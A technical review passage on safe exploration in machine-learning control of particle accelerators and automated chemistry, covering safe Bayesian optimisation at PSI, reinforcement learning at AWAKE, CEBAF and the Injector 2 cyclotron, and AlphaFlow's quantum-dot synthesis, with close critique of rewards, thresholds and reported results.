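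The safety limit in these tests was a minimum pulse energy, which matters when scientists are using the X-rays during tuning. Limiting electron losses would have been more important, since they can slowly demagnetise the undulators, but the optimiser didn't have access to the loss monitors at the time. The tests therefore don't show that the algorithm can protect the machine, only that it can respect a limit. Without the minimum, the optimiser kept trying settings that gave very weak pulses. Adding it made the optimiser avoid those settings and reach a higher final pulse energy, because there was less space to search.

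### 224 limits at HIPA

PSI's other machine, HIPA, leaves less room for error during exploration. It accelerates protons to 590 MeV in two cyclotrons, Injector 2 and the larger Ring, and its beam carries about 1.3 megawatts. If the reading on any loss monitor exceeds its limit, the interlock stops the beam.

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the quadrupole magnets that focus the beam entering Injector 2 to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings. A low sum can still include a reading close to its limit, so the optimiser also had separate limits for the 224 signals that can trip the interlock. Where a signal had a warning level below its trip level, the team used the warning level as the limit.

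As further precautions, the team required the pessimistic prediction to be at least 10% below the limit and allowed no step to change the settings by more than a tenth of their range. However, the pessimistic prediction was only one standard deviation above the mean. With a limit of 10, the mean plus one deviation could not exceed 9, so setting B in the example above, with a mean of 7 and a deviation of 2, would just pass. If the model is right, the true average loss at such a setting has a 7% chance of exceeding 10.

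For comparison, the team ran Nelder–Mead, Bayesian optimisation without limits, and CMA-ES, which tries a cloud of settings and moves the cloud towards the better ones:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 magnets, low beam current | Nelder–Mead | Over a limit at steps 2–4, interlock trip at step 12 |
| | Bayesian, no limits | Interlock trip at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | Over a limit at step 12, no trip |
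| | Safe Bayesian variants | No violations reported |
| 16 magnets, full beam current | CMA-ES | Interlock trip, stopped after 50 steps |
| | Safe Bayesian, one magnet at a time | Interlock trip, stopped after 110 steps |
| | Safe Bayesian, estimated best direction | Two runs, no trips |

In the low-current test, CMA-ES and the safe variants reached about the same final loss. The safe variants had clearly fewer violations, but there were too few runs to estimate violation rates.

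The full-current test is more relevant to daily operation, and in it a method meant to be safe tripped the interlock. The run used an earlier configuration with no 10% margin, which combined all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. Kirschner and colleagues attribute the trip to either that combination or noise in a signal very close to its limit. They recommend the more cautious settings from the low-current test but report no full-current run with them. The paper's summary slightly overstates the evidence by mentioning 16 parameters and 224 constraints together.

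A trip also leaves the optimiser's model without data from the settings where its predictions were most wrong, because the interlock stops the beam before the program records a measurement.

The step limit also shortened tuning at HIPA, where the feedback systems need time to settle after a big change. The variant without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish. In another test at SwissFEL, the pulse energy often dropped during tuning when the steps were unrestricted, and stayed much steadier when they were small. The final pulse energy was similar either way.

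### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Combining the 224 signals by taking the largest may have caused trouble. Even if each signal varies smoothly, the largest has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, and a model that assumes a smooth curve will underestimate the uncertainty of its predictions near a kink.

The choice of length scale matters just as much. Suppose the optimiser has made one accurate measurement, a loss of 3 against a limit of 10, and is considering a setting a tenth of the range away. HIPA's model starts from a cautious assumption, that an unmeasured setting has a loss of 10 with a deviation of 10. The same formula then gives:

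| Length scale, as a share of the range | Mean | Deviation | Mean plus one deviation | Allowed (9 or less)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 14.8 | No |
| 0.2 (used at HIPA) | 4.2 | 5.6 | 9.8 | No |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.7 | Yes |

The measurement is the same in all three rows. If the loss actually rises to 12 over that distance, an optimiser with the longest length scale will try the setting and trip the interlock, and its data could not have revealed the danger beforehand. Kirschner and colleagues show the same failure in a synthetic example, where a length scale of 0.5 leads to an unsafe measurement.

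Their remedy relies partly on a human operator. While the program searches along a line, it plots the predictions and the supposedly safe region so that the operator can check whether the curve looks too smooth or the region too large. A line is easy to plot, which is an advantage over searching 16 dimensions at once. They also warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the model didn't predict.

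Drift can also break the safety guarantee, because the original SafeOpt treats a setting as safe for the rest of the run once it has classified it as safe. If the machine warms up and losses rise, the algorithm can return to a setting that was safe earlier and trip the interlock. The PSI versions recalculate the safe region after each measurement, so they can remove a setting from it, but only after new data contradict the old. Bayesian optimisation performed poorly with a changing beam at ARES for the same reason. HIPA's feedback systems help by holding the beam steady during tuning.

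### Learning to steer at AWAKE

A Gaussian process can also predict how a machine responds to an action, and a reinforcement learning agent can then use those predictions. Researchers have tried this at AWAKE, a CERN experiment that accelerates electrons on waves in a plasma. The electrons first travel along a 12-metre beam line with ten steering magnets and ten position monitors. This beam line is a good place to explore because a lost beam can do hardly any damage there, according to *Hybrid actor-critic algorithm for quantum reinforcement learning at CERN beam lines* (2022).

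Anzalone reports that an earlier agent learned to steer this beam from scratch in about 350 steps, or half an hour. In *Ultra Fast Reinforcement Learning Demonstrated at CERN AWAKE*, Hirlaender, Lamminger and colleagues reduced this to a handful of steps. Their Gaussian processes use the current beam positions and a proposed change to the magnets to predict the next positions and the reward, which is minus the typical distance from the target path. The program applies the action with the best predicted result, adds the outcome to its data and repeats. Once the model is trained, the program can steer the beam from any starting position without a new search.

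An episode fails if the beam moves 1 cm off-centre and hits the wall. The program uses the model's uncertainty to estimate the probability of this, and can shrink any action that is too risky. In simulation, the beam sometimes hit the wall without this precaution and never did with it. On the real beam line, the team left the precaution off, and the beam still stayed clear of the wall. The real test supports the claim about speed, but the evidence that the precaution improves safety comes only from simulation.

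Hirlaender and colleagues also simulated drift by slowly varying the strength of the focusing magnets. The ordinary model failed, but the agent worked when they added time as a model input to give recent measurements more weight than old ones.

### How often the beam survives

A follow-up in 2026 showed how far this approach still is from reliable safety. Hirlaender, Mironova and colleagues, in *Causal GP-MPC*, built a simple piece of physics into the model, that a magnet can affect the beam only downstream of itself. In simulation, the new model needed about 40 steps of experience where the old one needed about 100. The table shows how often the beam avoided the wall in 50 simulated episodes, at several levels of measurement noise:

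| Noise, as a share of the distance to the wall | New model | Without the physics | Policy trained in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 44% | 100% |
| 5% | 74% | 32% | 100% |
| 10% | 54% | 6% | 98% |
| 20% | 12% | 2% | 70% |

Even with almost no noise, the new model lost the beam in more than a quarter of episodes. Its planner puts hard limits on the magnet changes, but as the paper describes it, the planner aims for the target path and has no limit on the beam's position. As with the tap in the shower example, limiting the actions did not keep the results within bounds. The policy in the last column did much better, but it had trained for a million simulated steps.

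The paper also ranks the new model first on total reward at every noise level, which seems to contradict the table. The reward may explain this. Every step earns a negative reward, and an episode ends when the beam is lost, with no penalty mentioned for losing it. At 20% noise, the simulator-trained policy lasted 40 steps on average and the new model 17, so the policy had more than twice as many steps in which to lose points. The shower's termination condition has the same flaw, but here it distorts the comparison between controllers, so survival time is the better measure.

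### Soft constraints that the agent learns

Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, also trained a model to predict a quantity that has to stay within a limit, but used its predictions only to penalize the agent. Their agent sets the strength of up to 197 accelerating cavities in a simulation of CEBAF, an electron accelerator in Virginia. It has to reduce heat and equipment trips while keeping the total energy gain within 2 MeV of 1,050 MeV.

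A second model learns to predict the energy gain from the agent's actions. When the prediction falls outside the band, the training algorithm applies a penalty of 5 for each MeV of excess or shortfall, multiplied by a fixed weight. The penalty goes directly into the update of the policy and leaves the reward alone. (As printed, the update subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would encourage the agent to miss the band. The results suggest that the actual program had the sign right.)

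This worked much better than putting the same penalty in the reward. On the full set of 197 cavities, the version with a neural network as its energy model reached the band in all 24 training runs, while a version with a simple formula missed it in two. With the penalty in the reward, the agent never reached the band for two of the three objectives and reached it in half the runs for the third. The formula's advantage is that an operator can read it. For a group of eight cavities, the learned formula was a plain weighted sum of their strengths, as expected from the physics.

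None of this makes exploration safe. The energy model is inaccurate early in training, so it steers the policy with bad predictions, and it gives no error bars that could be used to limit exploration. SafeOpt treats a setting as unsafe until there is evidence that it is safe, whereas this agent has to miss the band many times before its model becomes accurate. Those misses are acceptable in simulation, the only place the method has been tried.

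### The missing guarantees

Anzalone writes in a survey of the field that, of the existing reinforcement learning deployments on accelerators, "none provides formal safety guarantees." The PSI experiments appear to be a counterexample, because Anzalone counts bandit algorithms as reinforcement learning and SafeOpt is a bandit algorithm with a safety proof.

But the proof doesn't cover the optimisers that ran at PSI. The HIPA optimiser used a margin of one standard deviation, far less than the theorem requires, and the SwissFEL team set the model's smoothness by hand, with no way to check that it was right. The survey's statement therefore holds even under its own broad definition. When the safe optimiser's predictions failed at full beam current, HIPA's interlock protected the machine.

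## Training an agent on the PSI Injector 2 cyclotron

The optimisers at PSI avoided settings that their models predicted to be unsafe. In 2025, a team trained a reinforcement learning agent without such predictions on Injector 2, the smaller of HIPA's two cyclotrons. The agent learned what to avoid partly by triggering interlocks, and the team limited the consequences by using a very weak beam.

Transmutex, a Swiss company that wants to build a nuclear reactor fed by a steady supply of protons from an accelerator, ran the 12-day campaign with PSI. Each interruption of the beam would put thermal stress on the reactor's parts. *R&D for High Power Proton Cyclotrons* (Haj Tahar, 2025) puts the reliability of existing accelerators two to three orders of magnitude below what such a reactor requires. Transmutex hopes that automatic tuning will help close that gap.

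### How a small error grows

Injector 2 accelerates protons from 0.87 to 72 MeV. Magnets bend them into a widening spiral, and resonators push them forward on every lap with an oscillating electric field. After the last lap, another magnet steers the protons out of the machine. The last few laps have to be well separated, because protons that stray into the extraction equipment are lost and make it radioactive. *The High Intensity Proton Accelerator Facility* (Grillenberger, Baumgarten and Seidel, 2021) puts the highest acceptable loss at about 100 watts in any one place if people are to maintain the equipment there by hand.

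The team tested five configurations, which differed in how many laps the protons made. With all four resonators on, the protons gained about 1.2 MeV per lap and needed 60 laps. With only two on, they gained 0.8 MeV per lap and needed 89 laps, and their last laps were about a third closer together than with four. The other three configurations used three resonators and took 72, 73 and 74 laps.

The protons also have to arrive at each resonator when its field is near its peak. The field oscillates ten times per lap, or through 3,600 degrees, so if the magnets are 0.01% too weak, each lap takes 0.01% longer and the protons fall another 0.36 degrees behind. They are 26 degrees late after 72 laps and 32 degrees late after 89. Eight probes between the centre and the edge measure this timing error, called the phase error. During the campaign, the outer probes did become more sensitive to the main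 magnet current as the number of laps increased.

The agent controlled 14 settings: the main magnet current, the voltage of one resonator and the currents in 12 trim coils, which make small local corrections to the magnetic field. It observed the eight phases, the beam losses, the beam current, the number of laps and several temperatures.

### From 20 microamperes to 800

The team spent six weeks developing the agent in a physics simulation before using any beam time. *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology*, by Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, reports that operators first set up each configuration on the machine at about 2 milliamperes (mA), close to the normal current. The team then scanned the main magnet current and the resonator voltage to find where interlocks began, and chose the agent's ranges from the safe region. These ranges were hard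 limits on the agent's actions, and people had to find them before the agent could start.

The agent then trained during the day at 20 microamperes (µA). In the evening, the team froze the policy, so that the same readings always produced the same action, and left it in control overnight. On the last day, the team took a policy trained at 20 µA and tested it at up to 800 µA.

The agent trained with a 20 µA beam, which carries 1.4 kilowatts at 72 MeV, compared with 144 kilowatts at 2 mA. Snuverink, Bucher and colleagues report in *Machine Protection System for the Proposed TATTOOS Beamline at HIPA* that HIPA's machine protection system checks thousands of signals and turns the beam off within a few milliseconds if one leaves its allowed range. If the whole beam hit one component for 5 milliseconds, it would deposit about 7 joules at 20 µA and 720 joules at 2 mA. The weaker beam was also narrower,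 so the agent could use a wider range of settings, but it was still strong enough to give useful phase and loss readings.

The magnets also responded slowly. After a change in the main magnet current, the phase took about 60 seconds to settle, and an agent that acted sooner would have learned from misleading readings. The team therefore commanded twice the intended change for 7 seconds before returning to the intended value, which reduced the settling time to about 10 seconds. For example, if the field covered half of the remaining distance to its commanded value every 7 seconds, commanding twice the change would bring it to the intended value in 7 seconds. The team checked that the temporary overshoot stayed within the interlock limits.

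The training algorithm, TD3, also made good use of scarce beam time because it stores past steps and reuses them in many updates. It is an actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, so the agent is less likely to pursue an action just because one critic's prediction is too high.

### A reward for timing, loss and effort

The reward at each step was

$$R=-\frac12\left[\tanh\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)+\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta I}{30}\right)\right]-\frac{\lambda}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lvert I_j\rvert-P$$

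Here ΔI is the beam loss above its reference value, in nanoamperes (nA), I_j is the current in trim coil j, and λ sets the price of using the coils. P is a large penalty for triggering an interlock and is otherwise zero. The phase error ε combines the differences between the eight measured phases φ_i and their targets:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_i\,(\varphi_i-\varphi_i^{\text{ref}})^2}$$

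The weights w_i add up to 18 and are largest for the outer probes, where an error matters most for extraction. The tanh function is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1, so one extreme reading can't dominate the reward. The reward also changes little once losses are very large. Raising the excess loss from 0 to 30 nA lowers the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 60 to 90 nA lowers it by only 0.02.

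Each training episode started with a random change to the settings, and the agent had up to 40 steps to bring the reward above −0.08. Every step earned a negative reward and success ended the episode, so the agent did best by succeeding quickly. Ending episodes early is safer here than in the shower example.

The team equates the −0.08 threshold with phase errors of about 1 degree and trim coils at less than 20% of their range. The printed formula is much stricter. With no excess loss and no coil use, an error of 1 degree at all eight probes gives ε = √18 ≈ 4.24 and a reward of −½ tanh(0.424) ≈ −0.20. To reach −0.08, the agent would have to reduce the error to 0.38 degrees at every probe.

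The likely explanation is a missing division. Haj Tahar and colleagues call ε a weighted root-mean-square error, which would normally mean dividing the sum by the total weight of 18 before taking the square root. The table shows how much this matters:

| Error at every probe | Reward as printed | Reward with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38° | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1° | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 1.6° | −0.30 | −0.08 |

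With the division, an error of 1 degree leaves 0.03 for coil use and beam loss, which fits the team's description. A group that used the printed formula with the threshold of −0.08 would train its agent to a standard about four times as strict.

### Rolling back, then stopping

The team added its own software interlocks, which ran alongside HIPA's protection system. They triggered when a phase reading was invalid, when losses exceeded a limit, or when the extracted beam current differed from its normal value by more than 20%.

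After a first interlock, the program restored the last settings that had worked, with a small random change to keep the agent from alternating between the same two points. If a second interlock followed within 15 seconds, the program stopped the agent and entered a safe mode. The agent could not act again until the beam current had stayed within 20% of normal for at least 40 seconds. The program recorded the time, type and cause of every interlock.

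The rollback is a practical version of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can always go back. It works only if the old settings still produce a good beam, which is reasonable to assume over a few seconds but not guaranteed. The time limit was also tight, because the main magnet needed about 10 of the 15 seconds to settle.

None of this prevented the first interlock. The penalty could only teach the agent to avoid similar settings later.

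### What the training cost

In the table below, an agent has converged once it solves every later episode in fewer than ten steps:

| Laps | Resonators | Starting point | Steps to converge | Time | Interlocks (after convergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | From scratch | 535 | 4 h | 21 (3) |
| 73 | 3 | Surrogate model | 291 | 2 h 20 min | 12 (0) |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 laps | 1,117 | 5 h 50 min | 51 (3) |
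| 89 | 2 | From scratch | 114 | 52 min | 0 (0) |
| 60 | 4 | From scratch | 217 | 2 h 3 min | 4 (1) |

(The published tables mark the 89-lap agent as pretrained, but the accompanying text says that the agent that converged in 114 steps started from scratch.)

These are far fewer steps than the six million that the ARES policy needed in simulation. The task was also easier in some ways, because the operators had already found a good beam, the ranges were limited, and the agent only had to undo a random disturbance. Each step took between 19 and 34 seconds on average, well above the nominal 10. Resets and recovery from interlocks probably account for much of the difference.

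The five agents triggered a total of 88 interlocks. *Forecasting Particle Accelerator Interruptions Using Logistic LASSO Regression* (Li, Snuverink and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,192 interlocks during 53 days of HIPA operation in 2019, or about 22 a day, and estimates that each one took away about 25 seconds of beam time. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the campaign used its own definition of an interlock. But at 25 seconds each, 88 interlocks would take away 37 minutes, while the agents took 15 hours to converge, so the main drawback of learning at this low current was the beam time it used.

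The 51 interlocks at 74 laps mostly reflect how long that agent took to learn. Before convergence, it triggered one about every 23 steps, not much more often than the 72-lap agent, which triggered one about every 30. When training continued after convergence, the rates fell to about one in 130 and one in 140, so the agents had clearly learned to avoid interlocks, but not completely. Haj Tahar and colleagues write that interlocks disappeared after convergence at 72 laps, although their table lists three.

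The agent triggered no interlocks in the 89-lap configuration, which should have been the hardest because the beam was most sensitive to errors. The operators had triggered seven while setting it up. The team suggests that the agent converged quickly because it had a smaller range of settings to explore. The smaller range could also explain the lack of interlocks, in which case this agent's safe exploration was largely due to the operators' work and the narrow limits.

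### When pretraining helped and when it hurt

In three of the configurations, the team also tested whether an agent could start with some knowledge. For two of them, the team trained a surrogate model on about 27 million data points from the machine's archive, equivalent to about 60 days of operation, and let the agent practise on the model first. The surrogate had an R² of 0.99, so its errors had 1% of the variance of the data.

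At 73 laps, the team compared a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch on the same machine settings. The pretrained agent reached a high reward within a few episodes, while the other learned more slowly and erratically. In a test 12 hours later, the pretrained agent was still better.

At 89 laps, by contrast, the agent trained from scratch converged in under an hour, while the pretrained one fluctuated widely and never consistently reached the −0.08 threshold. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the surrogate and the real machine, which was running with only two resonators.

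The high R² did not rule this out. It is an average over the archive, so a model can score 0.99 and still be poor in a configuration that is rare in the data. R² also measures error relative to how much the data vary. If a phase varied by 10 degrees in the archive, a model with an R² of 0.99 would have a typical error of 1 degree, as large as the agent's target error.

Besides an accurate prediction of the phase, an agent needs to know how much the phase will move when it changes a setting. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a change in current will shift the phase by 10 degrees, but on the real machine it shifts it by 18. An agent correcting a 10-degree error will overshoot by 8 degrees, then overshoot the other way by 6.4, and so on. If the real shift were more than 20 degrees, the error would grow with every correction. Since the beam was most sensitive at 89 laps, such overshooting could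 explain the fluctuations, although the team did not establish the cause. The team had measured the machine's responses in the different configurations, and comparing these with the surrogate's predictions would be a simple test before pretraining.

The 60-lap agent could not use the archive at all, because PSI had installed the fourth resonator only at the end of 2024.

At 74 laps, the agent started with the policy from 73 laps and took longer to converge than any other. Haj Tahar concludes that this was worse than starting from scratch. However, the only results from scratch with three resonators come from 72 and 73 laps, and 74 laps may be harder. Either way, starting with a policy trained one lap away did not make convergence fast. A later conference abstract, *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Barchetti and colleagues,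 2026), calls the policies "highly configuration-specific". It also says that surrogate pretraining substantially reduced training time on the machine, but this was true of only one of the two configurations where the team tried it.

### Losses that crept up overnight

The frozen policies ran overnight in three configurations while a program occasionally disturbed the settings to imitate drift and faults. The policies corrected the disturbances without triggering an interlock, but beam losses rose gradually during the first run, which lasted from 7 pm to 7 am at 74 laps. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought the losses back to nearly zero.

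The success threshold probably helped to hide this drift. As Haj Tahar describes it, the agent monitors the reward and reacts when performance drops. In that run, the threshold was still −0.08, its value during training. The table shows how much excess loss the reward formula allows before it falls below a threshold, using the version with the division and assuming no coil use:

| Phase error | Loss allowed at −0.08 | Loss allowed at −0.06 |
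|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.8 nA | 3.6 nA |
| 0.5° | 3.3 nA | 2.1 nA |
| 1° | 1.8 nA | 0.6 nA |

The 74-lap agent had reduced losses to below 1 nA in training, so losses could increase several times and the result would still count as a success. The reward also adds the phase and loss terms, so a good phase can offset a growing loss. A separate limit on loss would have revealed the problem sooner.

For the other two overnight runs, at 89 and 60 laps, the team tightened the threshold to −0.06, and losses stayed low. The policy was frozen, so the stricter threshold could only make the agent act sooner or keep correcting for longer. The team instead describes the change as an incentive to tune better, which a frozen policy cannot respond to.

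It is also unclear how much the threshold contributed to the improvement, because the team changed the configuration at the same time. The 89-lap run is better evidence than the 60-lap run, since the 60-lap beam was the most stable and the 89-lap beam the most sensitive. On the other hand, retraining fixed the 74-lap problem, which suggests that the policy itself no longer suited the machine. If so, a tighter threshold would have prompted more corrections, but not necessarily good ones. Running the same configuration on two similar nights with different thresholds would help separate these explanations.

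*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Cyclotron Tuning* (Haj Tahar, 2026), a workshop abstract, reports robust autonomous operation overnight without interlocks. That is correct, but the 74-lap run would also pass a test based on interlocks. An interlock count shows only whether the machine crossed a limit, so it can stay at zero while the beam slowly gets worse.

### Resets that the agent did not choose

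For the final tests, the team used the 60-lap configuration and raised the current in stages over about an hour and a half. At each stage, a program changed the settings at random and the policy had to restore the beam:

| Current | Reward before | Reward after | Loss before | Loss after | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µA | −0.14 | −0.041 | 0.2 nA | 0.2 nA | 1 |
| 100 µA | −0.25 | −0.046 | 2.0 nA | 0.2 nA | 3 |
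| 200 µA | −0.12 | −0.049 | 0.2 nA | 0.2 nA | 1 |
| 300 µA | −0.77 | −0.060 | 95 nA | 0.3 nA | 3 |
| 500 µA | −0.33 | −0.062 | 7.0 nA | 0.2 nA | 3 |
| 800 µA | −0.54 | −0.069 | 23.3 nA | 0.3 nA | 5 |

The policy succeeded every time, at currents up to 40 times the one it had trained with. However, the final reward fell at every stage and ended only 0.011 above the threshold. The remaining loss accounts for at most 0.005 of the reward in any row, so nearly all of the decline must have come from larger phase errors or more coil use. These results don't show whether the policy would still succeed at the 2 mA or more that HIPA normally uses.

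Above 300 µA, some of the random resets produced unsafe combinations of settings and triggered an interlock before the policy could act. A stronger beam is wider and has less room for error, so the range of settings that was safe at 20 µA was no longer safe. The team narrowed the range and reduced the maximum step.

Changing the reward or the policy could not have prevented these interlocks, because the policy did not choose the resets. Safe exploration methods tend to focus on the agent's actions, but on a real machine, the program that prepares each episode also needs limits. This problem may not show up in a simulator, which can start an episode in any state without risk.

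The team reports that no interlocks occurred in the high-current tests, which can be true only if the team excluded interlocks caused by resets. Narrowing the range made the later disturbances milder, so the results at 500 and 800 µA aren't directly comparable with those at lower currents.

### Faster than the operators?

Haj Tahar also lists how long the operators took to fine-tune each new configuration. The team had allowed two hours for this, but they needed much less:

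| New configuration | Operators | Agent's training |
|---|---|---|
| 73 laps | 10 min, 3 interlocks | 2 h 20 min, 12 interlocks |
| 74 laps | 9 min, 3 interlocks | 5 h 50 min, 51 interlocks |
| 89 laps | 47 min, 7 interlocks | 52 min, 0 interlocks |
| 60 laps | 10 min, 0 interlocks | 2 h 3 min, 4 interlocks |

The operators were faster in all four cases, though only by five minutes at 89 laps. The agent also needed their set-up as a starting point, so its time must be added to theirs. Training an agent makes little sense for a configuration that the machine will use only briefly.

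Once trained, the policy could usually correct a disturbance in a few steps, or about a minute, and it could do this all night without an operator. That could be valuable after an equipment failure. In a test Haj Tahar describes, experienced operators and physicists took several minutes to find the best settings for HIPA's larger cyclotron with one of its four accelerating cavities switched off.

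But a policy can help after a failure only if it has trained for the configuration the failure leaves, and the poor transfer from 73 to 74 laps suggests that each configuration may need its own training. On a reactor's accelerator, engineers would presumably have to train the policy before the reactor depended on the beam, since dozens of interlocks during training are acceptable at 20 µA but not while the reactor is running. In their 2026 abstract, Haj Tahar and colleagues name safer transfer and learning across several configurations as the next steps.

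## Choosing reactions and moving molecules in the laboratory

The cyclotron team limited the damage from exploration by using a weak beam. Chemists can similarly work with tiny quantities, so that a bad choice ruins a droplet instead of a batch. Every trial still uses up material, and the agent usually can't examine the product directly. Its reward comes from an indirect signal, such as how much light a solution absorbs, and that signal can improve even when the product doesn't.

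An early example is the Deep Reaction Optimizer, which Zhou, Li and Zare described in 2017 in *Optimizing Chemical Reactions with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is a neural network with memory that proposes the next reaction conditions from the conditions and results of past trials. They first trained it on random mathematical functions with several peaks, then used it to tune four real reactions in sprayed microdroplets by changing the flow rate, voltage and pressure within fixed ranges. The reward r was the yield, measured with a mass spectrometer. The optimizer found its best conditions within 40 trials, or about half an hour, while CMA-ES, one of the methods tested at HIPA, needed more than 120 to match it.

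Training maximised the sum of each trial's gain over the best earlier trial:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(r_t-\max_{i<t} r_i\Bigr)$$

Zhou and colleagues say that this encourages the optimizer to reach the best conditions sooner. But yields of 20, 60, 60 and 60% give the same total, 40, as yields of 20, 30, 40 and 60%. As printed, the formula penalises trials that do worse than an earlier one, and it rewards speed only when a slow search would run out of trials.

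Yield is close to what a chemist wants, but the team used a less direct signal for a fifth reaction, which makes silver nanoparticles. It wanted particles about 100 nm across, so it rewarded absorbance at a wavelength of 500 nm. Absorbance also rises with the number of particles, so a batch with twice as many particles of the wrong size, each absorbing 60% as strongly, would score 20% higher than a batch of the right size.

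### A trillion recipes in a droplet

In *AlphaFlow*, Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a harder problem, in which the order of the steps matters. Their reactor at North Carolina State University grows quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. They aimed to grow a cadmium sulfide shell around cadmium selenide cores. Chemists usually do this one layer at a time, adding sulfur, washing off the excess, adding cadmium and washing again.

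The reaction takes place in a 10-microlitre droplet that moves back and forth through a tube. At each step, the agent could inject one of four liquids:

- oleylamine, which keeps the particles dispersed in the droplet's toluene
- sodium sulfide, the source of sulfur
- cadmium acetate, the source of cadmium
- formamide, which washes away leftovers.

With up to 20 injections, there are about a trillion possible sequences. The team fixed the choice of liquids, the amounts and the reaction times beforehand, but it did not rule out any order. The agent could, for example, add sulfide without oleylamine, which drives the particles out of the toluene and ruins the droplet. The team first tried all 64 possible sequences of three opening injections, and 45% of them failed.

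A termination condition ended the experiment when the droplet had too little toluene, too few particles or no readable absorption peak. One learned model estimated the chance that a droplet would survive each injection, and another predicted the reward. Before each injection, the agent compared all 256 possible sequences of the next four injections, multiplying each predicted reward by the chance that the droplet would survive long enough to earn it. If the droplet had a 90% chance of surviving each injection, a reward four injections away would count for 66% of its predicted value.

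While exploring, the agent favoured sequences with high or uncertain predictions. The safe optimisers at PSI instead avoided settings whose effects were too uncertain. AlphaFlow could try uncertain sequences because the worst likely outcome was a wasted droplet. Its learned models could be wrong, as could the tearing predictor on DIII-D, but each injection produced a real measurement to correct them.

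### Three versions of the reward

The reactor measures the product with light, using three signals:

| Signal | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Wavelength of the first absorption peak | Shell growth (a longer wavelength means a thicker shell) |
| Height of that peak compared with the valley beside it | Uniformity of particle size |
| Brightness of the light the particles emit | Few defects on their surfaces |

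The obvious reward is a weighted sum of the three. Volk and colleagues found that it could favour damaged particles. If the reactor adds sulfur and cadmium without washing in between, the peak moves to a much longer wavelength, but the particles become less uniform than slower growth would have made them. Some invented scores for the first two signals show the problem:

| Droplet | Growth | Uniformity | Average |
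|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| After slow growth with washing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| After fast growth without washing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The team then considered rewarding the slope of the weighted sum against wavelength, so that the agent would have to gain quality as the shell grew. This reward was also flawed, because the first injection of oleylamine lowers both the weighted sum and the wavelength. A fall in both gives a positive slope, just as a rise in both does, so the early loss increased the reward at later steps.

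The final reward still uses a slope fitted to the last eight measurements, but it counts only increases in the weighted sum and treats every change in wavelength as positive. A drop in quality can no longer be counted as progress. However, the reward treats a step that harms the particles much like one that achieves nothing, and only the termination condition penalises harm directly.

### The agent's recipe

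The exploration took 140 droplets and 920 injections, fewer than seven injections per droplet on average. The team then had the agent choose the sequence with the highest predicted reward, with no limit on its length. It repeated the same five injections six times:

| Recipe | One cycle |
|---|---|
| Conventional | Oleylamine, sulfide, wash, wash, cadmium, wash, wash |
| AlphaFlow | Oleylamine, sulfide, wash, cadmium, oleylamine |

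The shell stopped growing after three cycles with the conventional recipe but grew for all six with the agent's. The agent's recipe also shifted the absorption peak 26 nm further and made the particles 5.5 times as bright. Measurement noise can't explain the 26 nm difference, since five repeats of a conventional cycle agreed to within about 0.4 nm. The comparison was fair to the conventional recipe, because the team had optimised the concentrations for it. That optimisation also means the paper's claim that the agent had no prior knowledge applies only to the order of the injections.

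The age of the ingredients mattered more. The team had diluted its starting particles and used them over several weeks. When it repeated the comparison with a solution less than two days old, the particles kept growing through six cycles with both recipes, although the agent's recipe still gave brighter ones. The agent had found a recipe that suited the chemicals it was given, and some of its advantage came from working better with old ones.

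A longer wavelength doesn't prove that the new material formed a shell. Chemists normally limit oleylamine and wash often because leftover ingredients can form separate cadmium sulfide particles, but the agent's recipe adds more oleylamine and washes less. Volk and colleagues therefore measured the change in absorption energy in each cycle. The change corresponded to less than one atomic layer per cycle and closely matched that of an established high-temperature method that avoids stray particles. This optical evidence supports shell growth, but electron microscope images would be more direct. The team also closely reproduced the agent's optimised conditions in an ordinary batch reaction, which shows that they work outside a droplet but doesn't show where the cadmium sulfide went.

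In a second campaign, the agent kept this sequence and chose a volume of 1 to 10 microlitres and a reaction time of 40 to 400 seconds for each of 20 injections. By the fourth cycle, the peak-to-valley ratio was 40% higher than before, with the same growth.

The team fitted a surrogate model to this campaign's data and used it to compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation. In 100 simulated experiments, Bayesian optimisation never found a recipe in which the droplet survived all 20 injections, while the agent found one after four. But Bayesian optimisation had to choose all 40 numbers at once and got no score unless the droplet survived to the end, whereas the agent could react after every injection. The surrogate was also fitted to data the agent had collected, which Volk and colleagues acknowledge may have put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage.

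They then used more than 50,000 simulated experiments to find the surrogate's best recipe, and ran it on the real reactor. It did worse than the recipe the agent had found on the reactor itself. The surrogate had overestimated the peak wavelength by 15 nm, an error that such a thorough search could exploit.

### Lifting a molecule

A failed attempt can consume even less than a droplet. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to pull single molecules out of a layer on a silver surface. The tip of a scanning probe microscope bonds to one end of a flat molecule called PTCDA, and the agent moves the tip upwards. Neighbouring molecules hold the PTCDA in place, so on most paths the bond to the tip breaks. The molecule then drops back into its gap, and the tip returns to the start for the next attempt.

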